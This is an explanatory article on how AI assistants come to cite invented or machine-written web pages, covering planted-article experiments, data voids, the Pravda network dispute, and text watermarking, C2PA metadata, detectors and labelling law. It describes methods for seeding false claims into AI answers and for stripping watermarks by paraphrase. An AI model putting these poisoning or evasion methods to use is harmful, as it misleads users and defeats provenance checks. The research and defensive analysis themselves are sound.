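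Machine-written pages can make the copying faster. In *The AI Slop Loop*, lilyraynyc describes how Perplexity reported a Google ranking update from September 2025 that never happened, citing posts on the blogs of search marketing agencies. The posts were AI-generated, and the same story had spread to several other sites, probably because AI systems kept repeating it. A reader who saw two citations had some reason to think two agencies had noticed the same change.

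Bayes' rule shows how much independence matters. If $H$ means that a claim is true and $E$ means that a source makes the claim, then

$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$

The last fraction is how many times more likely the source is to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and each source is five times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. One source raises the odds to 5 to 99, or about 5%. Three independent sources multiply the original odds by 5 × 5 × 5, giving 125 to 99, or about 56%.

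Now suppose the second and third sources copied the first. They would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so each multiplies the odds by one. The probability stays at about 5%, even with a hundred copies.

Many real sources are somewhere in between. Suppose a writer takes a claim from another page but would catch it half the time if it were false. That writer is twice as likely to repeat the claim if it is true. With one original source and two such writers, each making a separate check, the odds are 5 × 2 × 2 to 99, and the probability is about 17%. An AI Overview would also add some evidence if it reliably left out fictional companies, but in the Brownsville case it apparently added none.

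Calling the phone numbers was more useful. The numbers came from the website, but whoever built the site couldn't make them ring in Rotterdam. If dead lines at every location are twenty times as likely for a fictional business as for a real one, the reporters' calls would reduce the 5% to about 0.25%. (All of these factors are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured them for assistants.)

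### 50,000 pages of statistics that nobody checked

The Brownsville website misled a search engine, but there is no evidence that anyone relied on the result. False figures from stateglobe.com seem to have spread further. In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt had an OpenAI model fill the new site with statistics on marketing, online shopping and web technology in 200 countries. Yesilyurt now works for Peec AI, which helps companies track how often they appear in AI answers. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) reports that the model produced 50,000 pages in a day and later 15,000 list articles, for about 50 dollars in total.

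The first account of the project, Yesilyurt's *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), differs in its details. It describes 60,000 pages with five main statistics each, which would make 300,000 figures. Yesilyurt calls every number invented, but a model wrote them and nobody checked them. A few may be close to the truth, by luck or because the model reproduced real data, though a reader has no way to tell which ones.

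Google indexed nearly the whole site within a week. Soon afterwards, Google updated its systems twice, and the site almost disappeared from the results. Its indexed pages now get only 5 to 20 impressions, but ChatGPT kept opening the site's pages. The table lists what Yesilyurt measured and what remains unknown.

| Measure | Count | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by ChatGPT-User in 30 days | About 72,000 | ChatGPT opened a page while answering someone |
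| Visits from ChatGPT since March | More than 10,000 | Someone followed a link from ChatGPT |
| Other domains that link to the site | More than 330 | Someone published a link |
| Citations in ChatGPT's answers | Unknown | An answer linked to the site |

Not every request leads to a citation, because an assistant can open a page and then not use it. In the logs described earlier, Perplexity's Sonar model cited only about a third of the relevant pages it visited. At that rate, about 24,000 of the 72,000 requests would have led to a citation, but nobody has measured the rate for ChatGPT.

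The 10,000 visits are better evidence that ChatGPT linked to the site, since people usually need a link to click. They average about 1,400 a month, or one visit for every fifty requests if the request rate was steady. The number of citations can't be calculated from the visits, because most people don't open the sources. Yesilyurt also found that stateglobe.com was the second most visible site, behind the data company Statista, for a few prompts tracked with Peec AI's own tool. With so few prompts, that ranking is weak evidence of how visible the site was in ChatGPT in general.

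The request count could include requests from programs that don't belong to OpenAI. Search Engine Journal points out that any program can call itself ChatGPT-User, and only its internet address shows whether it is OpenAI's. Yesilyurt checked addresses against OpenAI's published lists in March, but the October figure comes from the hosting company Cloudflare's crawl data. Most of the early traffic came from GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, which made more than 29,000 requests in the first twelve hours. OpenAI may have discarded the pages, but if it kept them, the false figures could also affect future models.

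According to Yesilyurt, the homepage had a notice about the experiment that people could see but crawlers could not. ChatGPT therefore had no warning from the site, and a person who followed a link to an inner page could have missed the notice too. This makes the experiment a harder test than one using a site that openly says its numbers are fake. In Journal du Net's *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt acknowledges the ethical problem that the people who asked ChatGPT those questions had never agreed to take part.

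According to Journal du Net, some of the numbers appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. Shopify, DHL and the web host Bluehost are among the companies that link to the site. Some of the other links may come from people who wrote about the experiment, since a marketing newsletter had featured it.

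KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) reports that Yesilyurt calls this process "citation laundering". A figure moves from a made-up page to an answer, then to a report, and looks more respectable each time. The German site also points out that Yesilyurt doesn't precisely identify the academic article or the research note, and that outsiders can't check the traffic data. All of these accounts depend on Yesilyurt, so by the reasoning above they count as one source. Yesilyurt also works in an industry that benefits when companies worry about their visibility in AI answers.

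ChatGPT plausibly led most of these writers to the site, because Google hardly showed it. But some could have found it during its first weeks in Google's results or through a link on another page. Anyone who later searches for the same figure may find the bank's note or the academic article instead of stateglobe.com. Both look like better sources than the site they relied on.

### When an invented claim takes hold and when it fails

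The stateglobe.com figures don't show how often such claims fail, because there was nothing to compare them with. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran controlled tests on ten assistants, four aimed mainly at English-speaking users and six at Chinese-speaking ones. They published articles on nine public sites about an invented concept that had no presence on the web, an invented product, and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each article contained distinctive made-up details, so the researchers could see when an answer had used it.

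They then asked every assistant five questions a day about each topic for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a made-up detail. The results depended heavily on the topic. The middle two columns of the table cover only the assistants that cited an article on that topic, starting from the day each first did so. The last column is an estimate for all ten assistants over the whole week, assuming the answers were divided about evenly between the topics.

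| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers with a citation, after the first one | Answers with a made-up detail, after the first citation | Estimated share of all answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion diluted the opinion articles. That can't explain the product's poor result, because nobody had written about the product before either. The difference may be that only a page about the invented concept can explain what it means, while an assistant asked which product to buy can recommend existing products without using the planted page. The researchers caution that they can't isolate one cause because the topics differed in several ways.

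The assistants often cited an article without repeating its made-up details. After Perplexity first cited an article on the invented concept, it did so in 13 of 35 answers, but none of the 35 contained a made-up detail. ChatGPT cited an article in 7 of 20 answers and repeated a detail in 2. Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, repeated details in 23 of 35. DeepSeek never cited any of the articles. Liu and colleagues measured whether the details appeared, not whether the assistant endorsed them, so an answer with a made-up detail may also have included a warning.

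To see whether the first concept was unusual, the team tested ten more invented topics, with three posts about each. For nine of them, at least one assistant cited a post or gave a made-up detail. For the other, no assistant did either. Across all ten topics, 32.4% of answers cited a post. These topics also had no real sources, so the rate doesn't apply to false claims about vaccines or elections, where an assistant would find plenty of reliable pages.

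Where a page appeared also mattered. In all five matched comparisons, articles showed up in answers sooner when they were on sites that the assistants already cited often. The researchers also put forty posts on a new site of their own, and no assistant cited any of them within a week. Stateglobe.com was also new when it succeeded, but it had tens of thousands of pages on thousands of narrow questions, and most of its reported effects are from months later.

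More posts were associated with more citations. The ten assistants produced 24 citations in about 50 answers on an invented topic with one post, and 128, an average of 2.6 per answer, on another with twenty posts. All of those links led back to the same research team, so a reader who took them for independent confirmation would have made the mistake in the arithmetic above. The topics were different, and ChatGPT never cited any of these posts, so the numbers don't measure precisely how much each additional post helps.

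The team removed the original 27 articles on the eleventh day, and citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted pages about the concept four days later. Other assistants also kept some citations. The assistants were probably using old copies from a cache or index. A correction can therefore take time to reach users after a page is deleted.

Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing service a small fee to publish thirteen posts about a fictional scientific technique. An hour after delivery, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of its details. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, but it does show that a buyer needs no technical knowledge to get a false claim into at least one assistant's answer.

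### Data voids

The invented concept did well because it filled a data void. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who studied data voids in ordinary search engines, identified five kinds, which Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, apply to assistants. A void can open when:

- news breaks and people search before reliable reports exist, as after the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, when false claims blamed left-wing groups
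- a group coins a new term, so its own pages are the only ones that use it
- serious writers abandon an old term that people still search for
- two wordings of the same question lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018
- a question contains a false or offensive premise that reliable sources don't address

A subject with thousands of good pages can still contain a void, because a void is a lack of good pages for a particular query. An assistant that uses query fan-out, which splits a question into narrower searches, can therefore reach a void even when the question is broad. On an ordinary results page, readers can spot a void from the odd mix of blogs and forums, but an assistant turns the same pages into fluent paragraphs that look much like its answers on well-covered subjects.

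Guerra and colleagues constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The rate was 42.3% for pages on sites that search engines could find fairly easily. If the experiment used its three levels of site visibility equally often, the rate at the lowest level was about 8%. A data void makes it easier for a false page to be cited, but the search engine still has to find the page.

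Users could do little to protect themselves. The planted content succeeded slightly less often, and drew slightly more warnings, when questions were sceptical rather than neutral or enthusiastic, but the researchers found no evidence of a large difference. They could rule out that switching assistants or asking more sceptically halves the odds of success. Only 26.8% of the planted content that an assistant cited or used came with a warning. These rates apply to people who ask about the obscure subject, often because someone has told them to look it up. Few users would come across such a page by accident.

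In a well-known demonstration, a BBC reporter wrote an article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. ProPublica notes that both Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim. Google's AI did so within 24 hours, according to Myle's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*. Nobody else had ranked tech journalists by this skill, so no other page contradicted him. The result may not hold for subjects that many people have written about. But because a person wrote the article, removing all machine-written pages from the index would not have prevented the false answers.

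A Google spokesperson told ProPublica that AI Overviews show reliable information for the vast majority of queries, but that high-quality pages may not exist for uncommon search terms, which in effect describes a data void. That is probably true, and it is why a high average accuracy isn't very reassuring. In April 2026, The New York Times reported an analysis that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten, a result that Google disputes. Such an average depends mostly on which questions the researchers choose, and it could hide a much lower rate for companies that nobody has written about.

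Scam shops appear to benefit from the same weakness. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These included sites that impersonated real retailers or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were affected most, as one would expect if fewer genuine pages compete with the fake shop. The study doesn't establish how many of the sites were machine-written.

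### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

Data voids are also central to a disagreement about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on fifteen false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard attributed this to a deliberate flood of articles. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read its websites, so the articles may be intended mainly for search engines and the companies that train language models. Critics of the network call this tactic "LLM grooming".

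Maxim Alyukov and colleagues replied that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They found little evidence of grooming in their smaller audit of four chatbots, in which 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. According to Guerra and colleagues, Alyukov's team concluded that the references came from data voids rather than from flooding the web with disinformation. On this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site mainly when a question is so specific that hardly anyone else has covered it.

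Much of the difference between a third and 5% could come from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts took a claim for granted or imitated someone who wanted to spread it. Its figure describes how chatbots handle the network's material under pressure, not how often an ordinary user meets that material. The reply comes closer to ordinary use, but four chatbots and a short list of questions are too few to show that the problem is rare everywhere. Both audits also tested products from 2025, which the companies have since replaced or changed.

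The disagreement about causes is harder to settle because flooding and data voids can work together. Propaganda can fill a void only if someone has published it, and a network that publishes millions of articles in dozens of languages will have a page ready for many voids. The newer experiments partly support both explanations. In the tests by Guerra and colleagues, one page was often enough, so an assistant can repeat a false claim without any flood. Liu and colleagues found more citations for topics with more posts, so volume may still help. Neither experiment tested the most serious form of the grooming claim, that a flood can displace good sources on a subject that reliable outlets cover well. The weak results for the opinion articles suggest that this would be much harder, but there were only nine of those articles, and the Pravda network publishes thousands a day.

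## Marking and detecting machine-written text

ProPublica's reporters could tell that a model had probably written the Brownsville website because the site's maker had left a message about the "next prompt" in the code. Few pages contain such a slip, so a search engine needs a more dependable way to recognise machine-written pages. The company whose model writes the text can hide a statistical watermark in the choice of words. The software that creates a file can attach a signed statement of where the file came from. For unmarked pages, the search engine can run an AI-text detector.

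### How a watermark gets into the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes only how the software picks. The best-known deployed example is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems, describes its method as tournament sampling. A simplified version with whole words and a single round works like this:

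1. The software combines the last four words with a secret key to get a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, in effect by tossing a coin for each.
3. The software draws two candidates at their usual probabilities.
4. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text, and chance settles a tie.

Suppose the text so far is "The best time to weed is after", and the model gives "rain" a probability of 60%, "watering" 30% and "lunch" 10%. The watermark draws two words from these probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If "rain" scores 0 and the others score 1, "rain" is chosen only when both draws are "rain", which happens 36% of the time. With the opposite scores, it is chosen 84% of the time. These average to the original 60%, so over many positions the watermark doesn't favour any particular word.

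Users don't seem to notice watermarks in AI text. *Watermarking* reports a test on about 20 million live Gemini responses that found no statistically significant loss of quality in users' feedback. When Anthropic began to mark Claude's text in August 2026, some people complained that watermarks make AI writing worse. Experts reject that claim in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

### How a detector tests for the watermark

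Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and count how many words have a 1. In text without the watermark, about half of them should. If $k$ of $n$ words score 1, the result is

$z=\frac{k-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$

which measures how far the count is above one half, in standard deviations. If 240 of 400 words score 1, $z$ is (240 − 200)/10, or 4.0. Coin tosses would give a result that high only about once in 30,000 tries. In a passage of 100 words with the same 60% share, $z$ is only 2.0, which happens by chance about once in 44 tries. Short texts are therefore much harder to classify.

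Predictable text is harder too. If $C$ is the probability that both draws produce the same word, the expected share of words that score 1 is

$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-C}{4}$

In the weeding example, $C$ is 0.46 and the expected share is 63.5%. When the next word is certain, as when the model copies a phone number, both candidates are the same and the expected share is 50%, so the word gives no evidence of a watermark. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each word by running several rounds with separate scores, but the extra rounds don't help when the next word is certain.

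The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the scores are independent. A page that repeats the same sentence gets the same scores each time, so a detector has to ignore the repeats or it will overstate its certainty.

### Loss through editing, paraphrase and translation

Each score depends on a word and the four before it. If someone replaces a random 15% of the words, all five are unchanged only 44% of the time ($0.85^5$). In the 400-word example, the expected number of words that score 1 falls from 240 to about 218, and $z$ drops from 4.0 to 1.8. A real system with several rounds starts with more evidence, so it can lose more before detection fails. The table shows test results for versions of SynthID-Text.

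| What happened to the marked text | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of words deleted, or random tokens inserted | *ByteMark* | Marked text scored above human text in at least 95% of comparisons |
| 30% of the passage rephrased by a model | *TTMark* | Detector missed at least 13%, at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
| 30% translated into another language and back | *TTMark* | Detector missed at least 12%, at the same rate |
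| Text paraphrased | *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* | 58 of 59 detections lost |

The result in *ByteMark* (2026) looks the best, but it measures only how well the scores separate the two groups. The paper warns that a detector with a threshold chosen for unedited text can still miss many edited texts. The figures for *TTMark* (2026) are minimums. Its different watermark signal raised detection by 13.3 and 12.3 percentage points, so plain SynthID-Text must have missed at least that share of texts.

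The last row comes from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a study of whether a court could rely on watermarks. It used SynthID as configured in the open-source toolkit MarkLLM, not Google's own deployment. Even before paraphrasing, the detector recognised only 20% of the marked texts and returned "uncertain" for the rest. It also flagged 5.4% of human texts. These figures are so much worse than those in *ByteMark* that the toolkit's settings probably explain much of the difference. The figures shouldn't be treated as Google's error rates. The drop in detection after paraphrasing is easier to believe, because new words produce new seeds. The paper also cites an earlier test in which SynthID's detection rate was 50% after a paraphrase and 23% after translation.

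Removing a watermark takes little skill. A publisher can paste the text into a second model and ask for a rewrite, but the second model must not watermark its own output, or the rewritten text will carry that watermark instead. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control how it picks words, so they can switch the watermark off.

Researchers are working on watermarks that depend on meaning instead of exact words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes one that did better than the methods it was compared with after the text was translated into German and French, though it too became weaker as more words were edited.

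### Which assistants mark their text, and who can check

Anthropic has marked Claude's output worldwide since August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex only in the EU, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, get the watermark only if they opt in.

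Those limits exclude much of the text that matters for search. If someone in Ohio published ChatGPT's list of the best project-management tools, the text would have no watermark. People who generate thousands of pages usually do so through the API, and their text would have no watermark either unless they requested one, which would be against their interests.

A search engine also needs the key or access to a detection service. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first. This caution is reasonable, because a publisher with unlimited access could edit a page until the detector no longer found the watermark. But the restriction may stop Google from checking whether ChatGPT wrote a page. OpenAI can always check for its own watermark,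 so it is in the best position to find pages that ChatGPT wrote and to break the loop in the Graphite simulations.

### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. Under *Content Credentials*, the software that makes the file writes statements called assertions, for example that a generative model produced the content. It then combines them into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the software usually stores inside the file.

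The software ties the manifest to the content by including a hash, a short code calculated from the file's data. If anyone changes the content, the hash no longer matches. Anyone can check the signature with the signer's public key, so checking a manifest, unlike detecting a watermark, requires no secret and involves almost no statistical error. But the signature proves only that a particular signer made the statement about this exact content. The statement can be wrong, and the lack of a manifest doesn't show where a file came from.

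The method suits photographs better than articles. People usually share a photograph as a file, but they copy and paste text between programs. If someone pastes ChatGPT's answer into a website's editor, the website's software creates a new HTML page, which can carry a manifest only if that software adds one. C2PA's implementation guidance lists text as a format that does not support embedding and suggests storing such manifests in a separate repository.

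Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard offers three ways to attach a manifest to text. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is a software library that implements them. A web page can hold the manifest in an HTML tag, and a structured text file can hold it in a comment. For plain text, the library turns the manifest into invisible characters that stay with the words when someone copies them.

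In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) raised objections to the invisible characters with the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard for digital text. The characters are variation selectors, which are meant to select the form of the preceding character, and C2PA's use of them breaks Unicode's rules. Each represents one byte, so a 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to an article of perhaps 300 words. Software that cleans up pasted text could easily delete them.

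Signed metadata may be more useful to publishers such as newspapers, which want readers and search engines to know who they are and so have a reason to sign their articles and keep the signatures intact. The maker of a fake company website has no reason to sign a statement that a model wrote it.

### Filtering one million pages

A detector doesn't need the publisher's cooperation. A search engine could run one when it adds a page to the index. This takes one check per page, but any mistake affects every later question. The search engine could also filter the candidate pages for each question, and keep a flagged page if nothing else covers the subject.

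The table shows what would happen to one million English pages under different error rates. In the first three rows, the assumed share of machine-written pages is 33%, close to the estimate by Visokay and colleagues. In the last row, it is 1%, as in a collection of mostly official or academic sites.

| Machine-written pages at the start | Share of those caught | Share of human pages flagged | Human pages removed | Machine-written pages left | Machine-written share afterwards |
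|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330,000 | 72% | 4.5% | 30,150 | 92,400 | 12.6% |
| 330,000 | 97% | 0.01% | 67 | 9,900 | 1.5% |
| 330,000 | 69% | 0.01% | 67 | 102,300 | 13.2% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 4.5% | 44,550 | 2,800 | 0.3% |

The 72% and 4.5% are the rates Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram. The second row uses the commercial Pangram 4, which caught 97% on average in *IdeaLens* and flagged two of 20,100 old pages. The third row uses the same false positive rate but takes its 31% miss rate from the Northwestern team's test on AI news sites.

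At these rates, Pangram 4 would wrongly remove very little human writing, but in an index of ten billion similar pages that would still be about 670,000 pages. Those mistakes might be concentrated on certain sites, because a detector that misclassifies an author's style on one page may do so on every page. The number of machine-written pages left depends on how much publishers disguise their text. It rises tenfold between the second and third rows, though both catch rates come from tests of Pangram's commercial detectors.

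In the last row, 86% of the pages that the filter removes are written by humans. The detector is as good as in the first row, but there are so few machine-written pages that false alarms outnumber correct detections. A search engine would need to use a much stricter threshold for such sites or not filter them at all.

A watermark could in theory produce fewer false alarms than the forensic test. With a cut-off of $z=4$, a watermark test would remove about 21 of the 670,000 human pages by chance, while the forensic test, at its rate of 5.4%, would remove about 36,000. *Watermarking* proposes that auditors set separate limits for wrongly attributing text to a model and wrongly clearing it, and leave the cases in between undecided. The paper also warns that an average score on a benchmark guarantees nothing about later texts, which applies equally to the rates in the table.

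Editing is a problem for detectors too, as the *IdeaLens* and *SnapJudge* tests showed. A detector that analyzes only wording may also flag a machine translation of a human-written article, because a model chose the words.

Removing correctly identified machine-written pages can also make answers worse. When Chen and colleagues filtered machine-written texts out of search results in their simulation, answer accuracy fell on all four datasets.

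### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to make their text, images, audio and video detectable and "marked in a machine-readable format" (European Union, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). The duty applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). That extension has now ended. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products that the December date affects.

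Breaches of the AI Act's transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty to mark machine-written text does not cover source code or standard editing such as grammar correction. Nobody has to label content from before August 2026, so most machine-written pages already on the web can lawfully stay unmarked.

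The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice does, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Under the code, most content should carry both signed metadata and a watermark. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a watermark alone is enough for raw text, which can't carry metadata. The code exempts texts under 200 tokens. In the simplified test above, a 200-token text with 60% of words scoring 1 would have a $z$ of only 2.8, so the exemption makes statistical sense.

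The code also lets companies restrict detection of raw text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until the technology improves. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detection systems work together. IPTC describes two options: a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector, or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Either could eventually let a search engine check a page without querying every AI company's detector.

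As of 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the part of the code for providers. The European Commission's list (2026) does not include xAI, the maker of Grokipedia. The law also applies to companies that haven't signed, but they have to show in another way that they comply.

Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers when they use AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as review. Combined with the rules for AI companies, this duty can produce odd results. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also appears in text that Claude only proofread, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without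 a label.

China's rules, which took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places the hidden label in the file's metadata, so it has the same weakness as C2PA when text is copied. A mandatory national standard sets out the format, as Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains. The visible label may survive copying. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that text copied from Qingyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, includes a disclaimer. The rules forbid people to tamper with labels, but the disclaimer is easy to delete.

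China also requires platforms to verify and preserve labels, according to the entry for *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that provide or use AI systems, and doesn't require search engines to look for marks in the pages they index or cite.

### Do assistants use these signals to choose citations?

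The companies' statements discussed in earlier sections don't document any use of watermarks or detectors. Neither Google's conditions for its AI features nor the filters that OpenAI described to the Guardian include a test for machine writing. Either company could use these tools without announcing it.

ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia show that ChatGPT had no general ban on machine-written pages in January 2026. It is harder to tell how assistants treat watermarked pages. Google had tested its text watermark on live Gemini responses by 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI didn't announce theirs until the second half of 2026. Earlier audits therefore can't show how assistants treat pages with Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermarks.

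### Origin, truth and independence

The main objection to filtering is that a page's origin doesn't establish whether its content is true. The EU's code makes the same distinction, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), because its labels show that content is of artificial origin but not whether it is trustworthy.

A filter for machine-written text could remove much accurate material. Suppose a Danish health agency has a model translate its vaccination advice into English. The EU's guidelines don't exempt translations from marking, so the English version would carry a watermark even though experts wrote every recommendation in it. A filter would remove it and keep a false page that a person wrote, such as the BBC reporter's article about hot dogs. In the NAVER experiment, the optimised synthetic pages were correct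 more often than the originals, so a filter that caught every synthetic page would have removed the more accurate set. Filtering would most harm people who write in a second language and use a model to polish their text, and readers whose language has few original pages on a subject.

This is a convincing argument against removing pages only because a model wrote them. Knowing that a model wrote a page is still useful, though, because it helps readers judge whether sources are independent. Two people who describe the same product may have tried it separately, while two pages that one model wrote from memory probably depend on the same training data and may share the same mistake.

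The Bayes calculation from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, and four pages make it, each five times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. If the pages are independent, the probability rises to 86%. If three of them carry the same company's watermark and together count as only one page, it rises only to 20%. A watermark is more informative here than an ordinary detector because it can show that several pages came from the same company's models.

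Counting three watermarked pages as one source can give them too little weight. If three garden centres each measure how quickly their grass seed sprouts and use Claude to write up the results, the measurements are independent even though the wording isn't. An assistant would have to check where the facts came from, and a watermark can only indicate when that check is worth doing.

The absence of a watermark is even less informative, because people who take their facts from ChatGPT but write the article themselves don't leave one.

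## Weighting sources: search spam rules, reliability ratings and source-aware answering

A search engine can also judge a page by who published it and why, whether or not a model wrote the text. Source weighting gives some sources more influence than others in retrieval, ranking or the answer itself. The corrections tested on paired passages respond to style, but source weighting could lower the rank of a false page written by a person without demoting an accurate machine-written one.

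### Google's rule against scaled content abuse

In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against scaled content abuse, which it defines as publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Examples include using generative AI to produce many pages that add no value, stitching together text from other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide their number. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that, while an older policy dealt with automatically generated text, the new one lets the company act whether people, software or both made the pages.

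Google has never banned machine-written pages as such. Sullivan and Nelson (2023), writing for its search quality team, said that publishers had long used automation and that appropriate use of AI was within the guidelines. In its current guidance, Google calls generative AI particularly useful for researching a topic and for adding structure to original content. A garden centre that has a model write up its own seed measurements should therefore be safe, but a site with a thousand pages of lawn advice that a model assembled from other sites probably isn't.

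Many cases are harder to judge. The optimised pages in the NAVER experiment combined text from other pages but were correct more often than the originals, so Google would have to decide whether a clearer summary adds value. Grokipedia has millions of machine-written articles, many adapted from Wikipedia, but xAI presumably wants people to read them.

The rule also applies only to "many pages", so it wouldn't cover the BBC reporter's single article about hot dogs. The Brownsville website might fall under Google's separate policy on scams, which covers sites that intentionally display false information about a business. But Google would first have to find out the information was false, and ProPublica's reporters had to check phone numbers and executives to do that.

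Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and Google may remove more of its pages if it keeps trying to get around the rules. According to Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), that spring's changes reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in the results by 45%, more than the 40% the company had expected. The figure is Google's own and covers ranking changes as well as the new spam policies, so it doesn't show how much the rule on scaled content achieved.

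Google also weights whole domains, generally assuming that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its site. A good local newspaper's new article can therefore rank well before anyone links to it. This also gives marketers a reason to place their pages on trusted sites, as Liu and colleagues showed for AI answers with their planted articles.

Google's site reputation policy is meant to stop people from borrowing a site's standing in this way. Google can penalise these pages outside the European Economic Area, but inside it may instead treat them as separate from the main site and rank them on their own merits. The European version seems better suited to source weighting because it removes the borrowed advantage without adding a penalty.

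### Do the spam rules affect AI answers?

On 15 May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies to cover generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update applied existing rules and added none. The rules must already have had some effect on AI Overviews, because a page removed from Google's index can't appear in them. Lowering a page's rank is less reliable than removing it, because Overviews often cite pages from outside the top 100 results for the user's question. A spam penalty would presumably also lower the page's rank for the narrower queries that Google generates from the question, which should reduce this problem.

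The new wording covers AI responses "in Google Search", so it doesn't clearly cover the separate Gemini app. It doesn't apply to other companies' assistants. ChatGPT kept opening pages from stateglobe.com after the site had almost vanished from Google's results. Crowe reports opposite cases, in which major publishers lost most of their ChatGPT citations but kept their Google rankings. OpenAI therefore can't rely on Google's spam team to protect ChatGPT's users.

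*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes another example, from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Websites of unknown origin posed as local news and targeted key House races. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products did not promote them. The spam rules may be the reason, but Google could also have ranked the sites low because they were new and had few links.

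### Reliability ratings from NewsGuard

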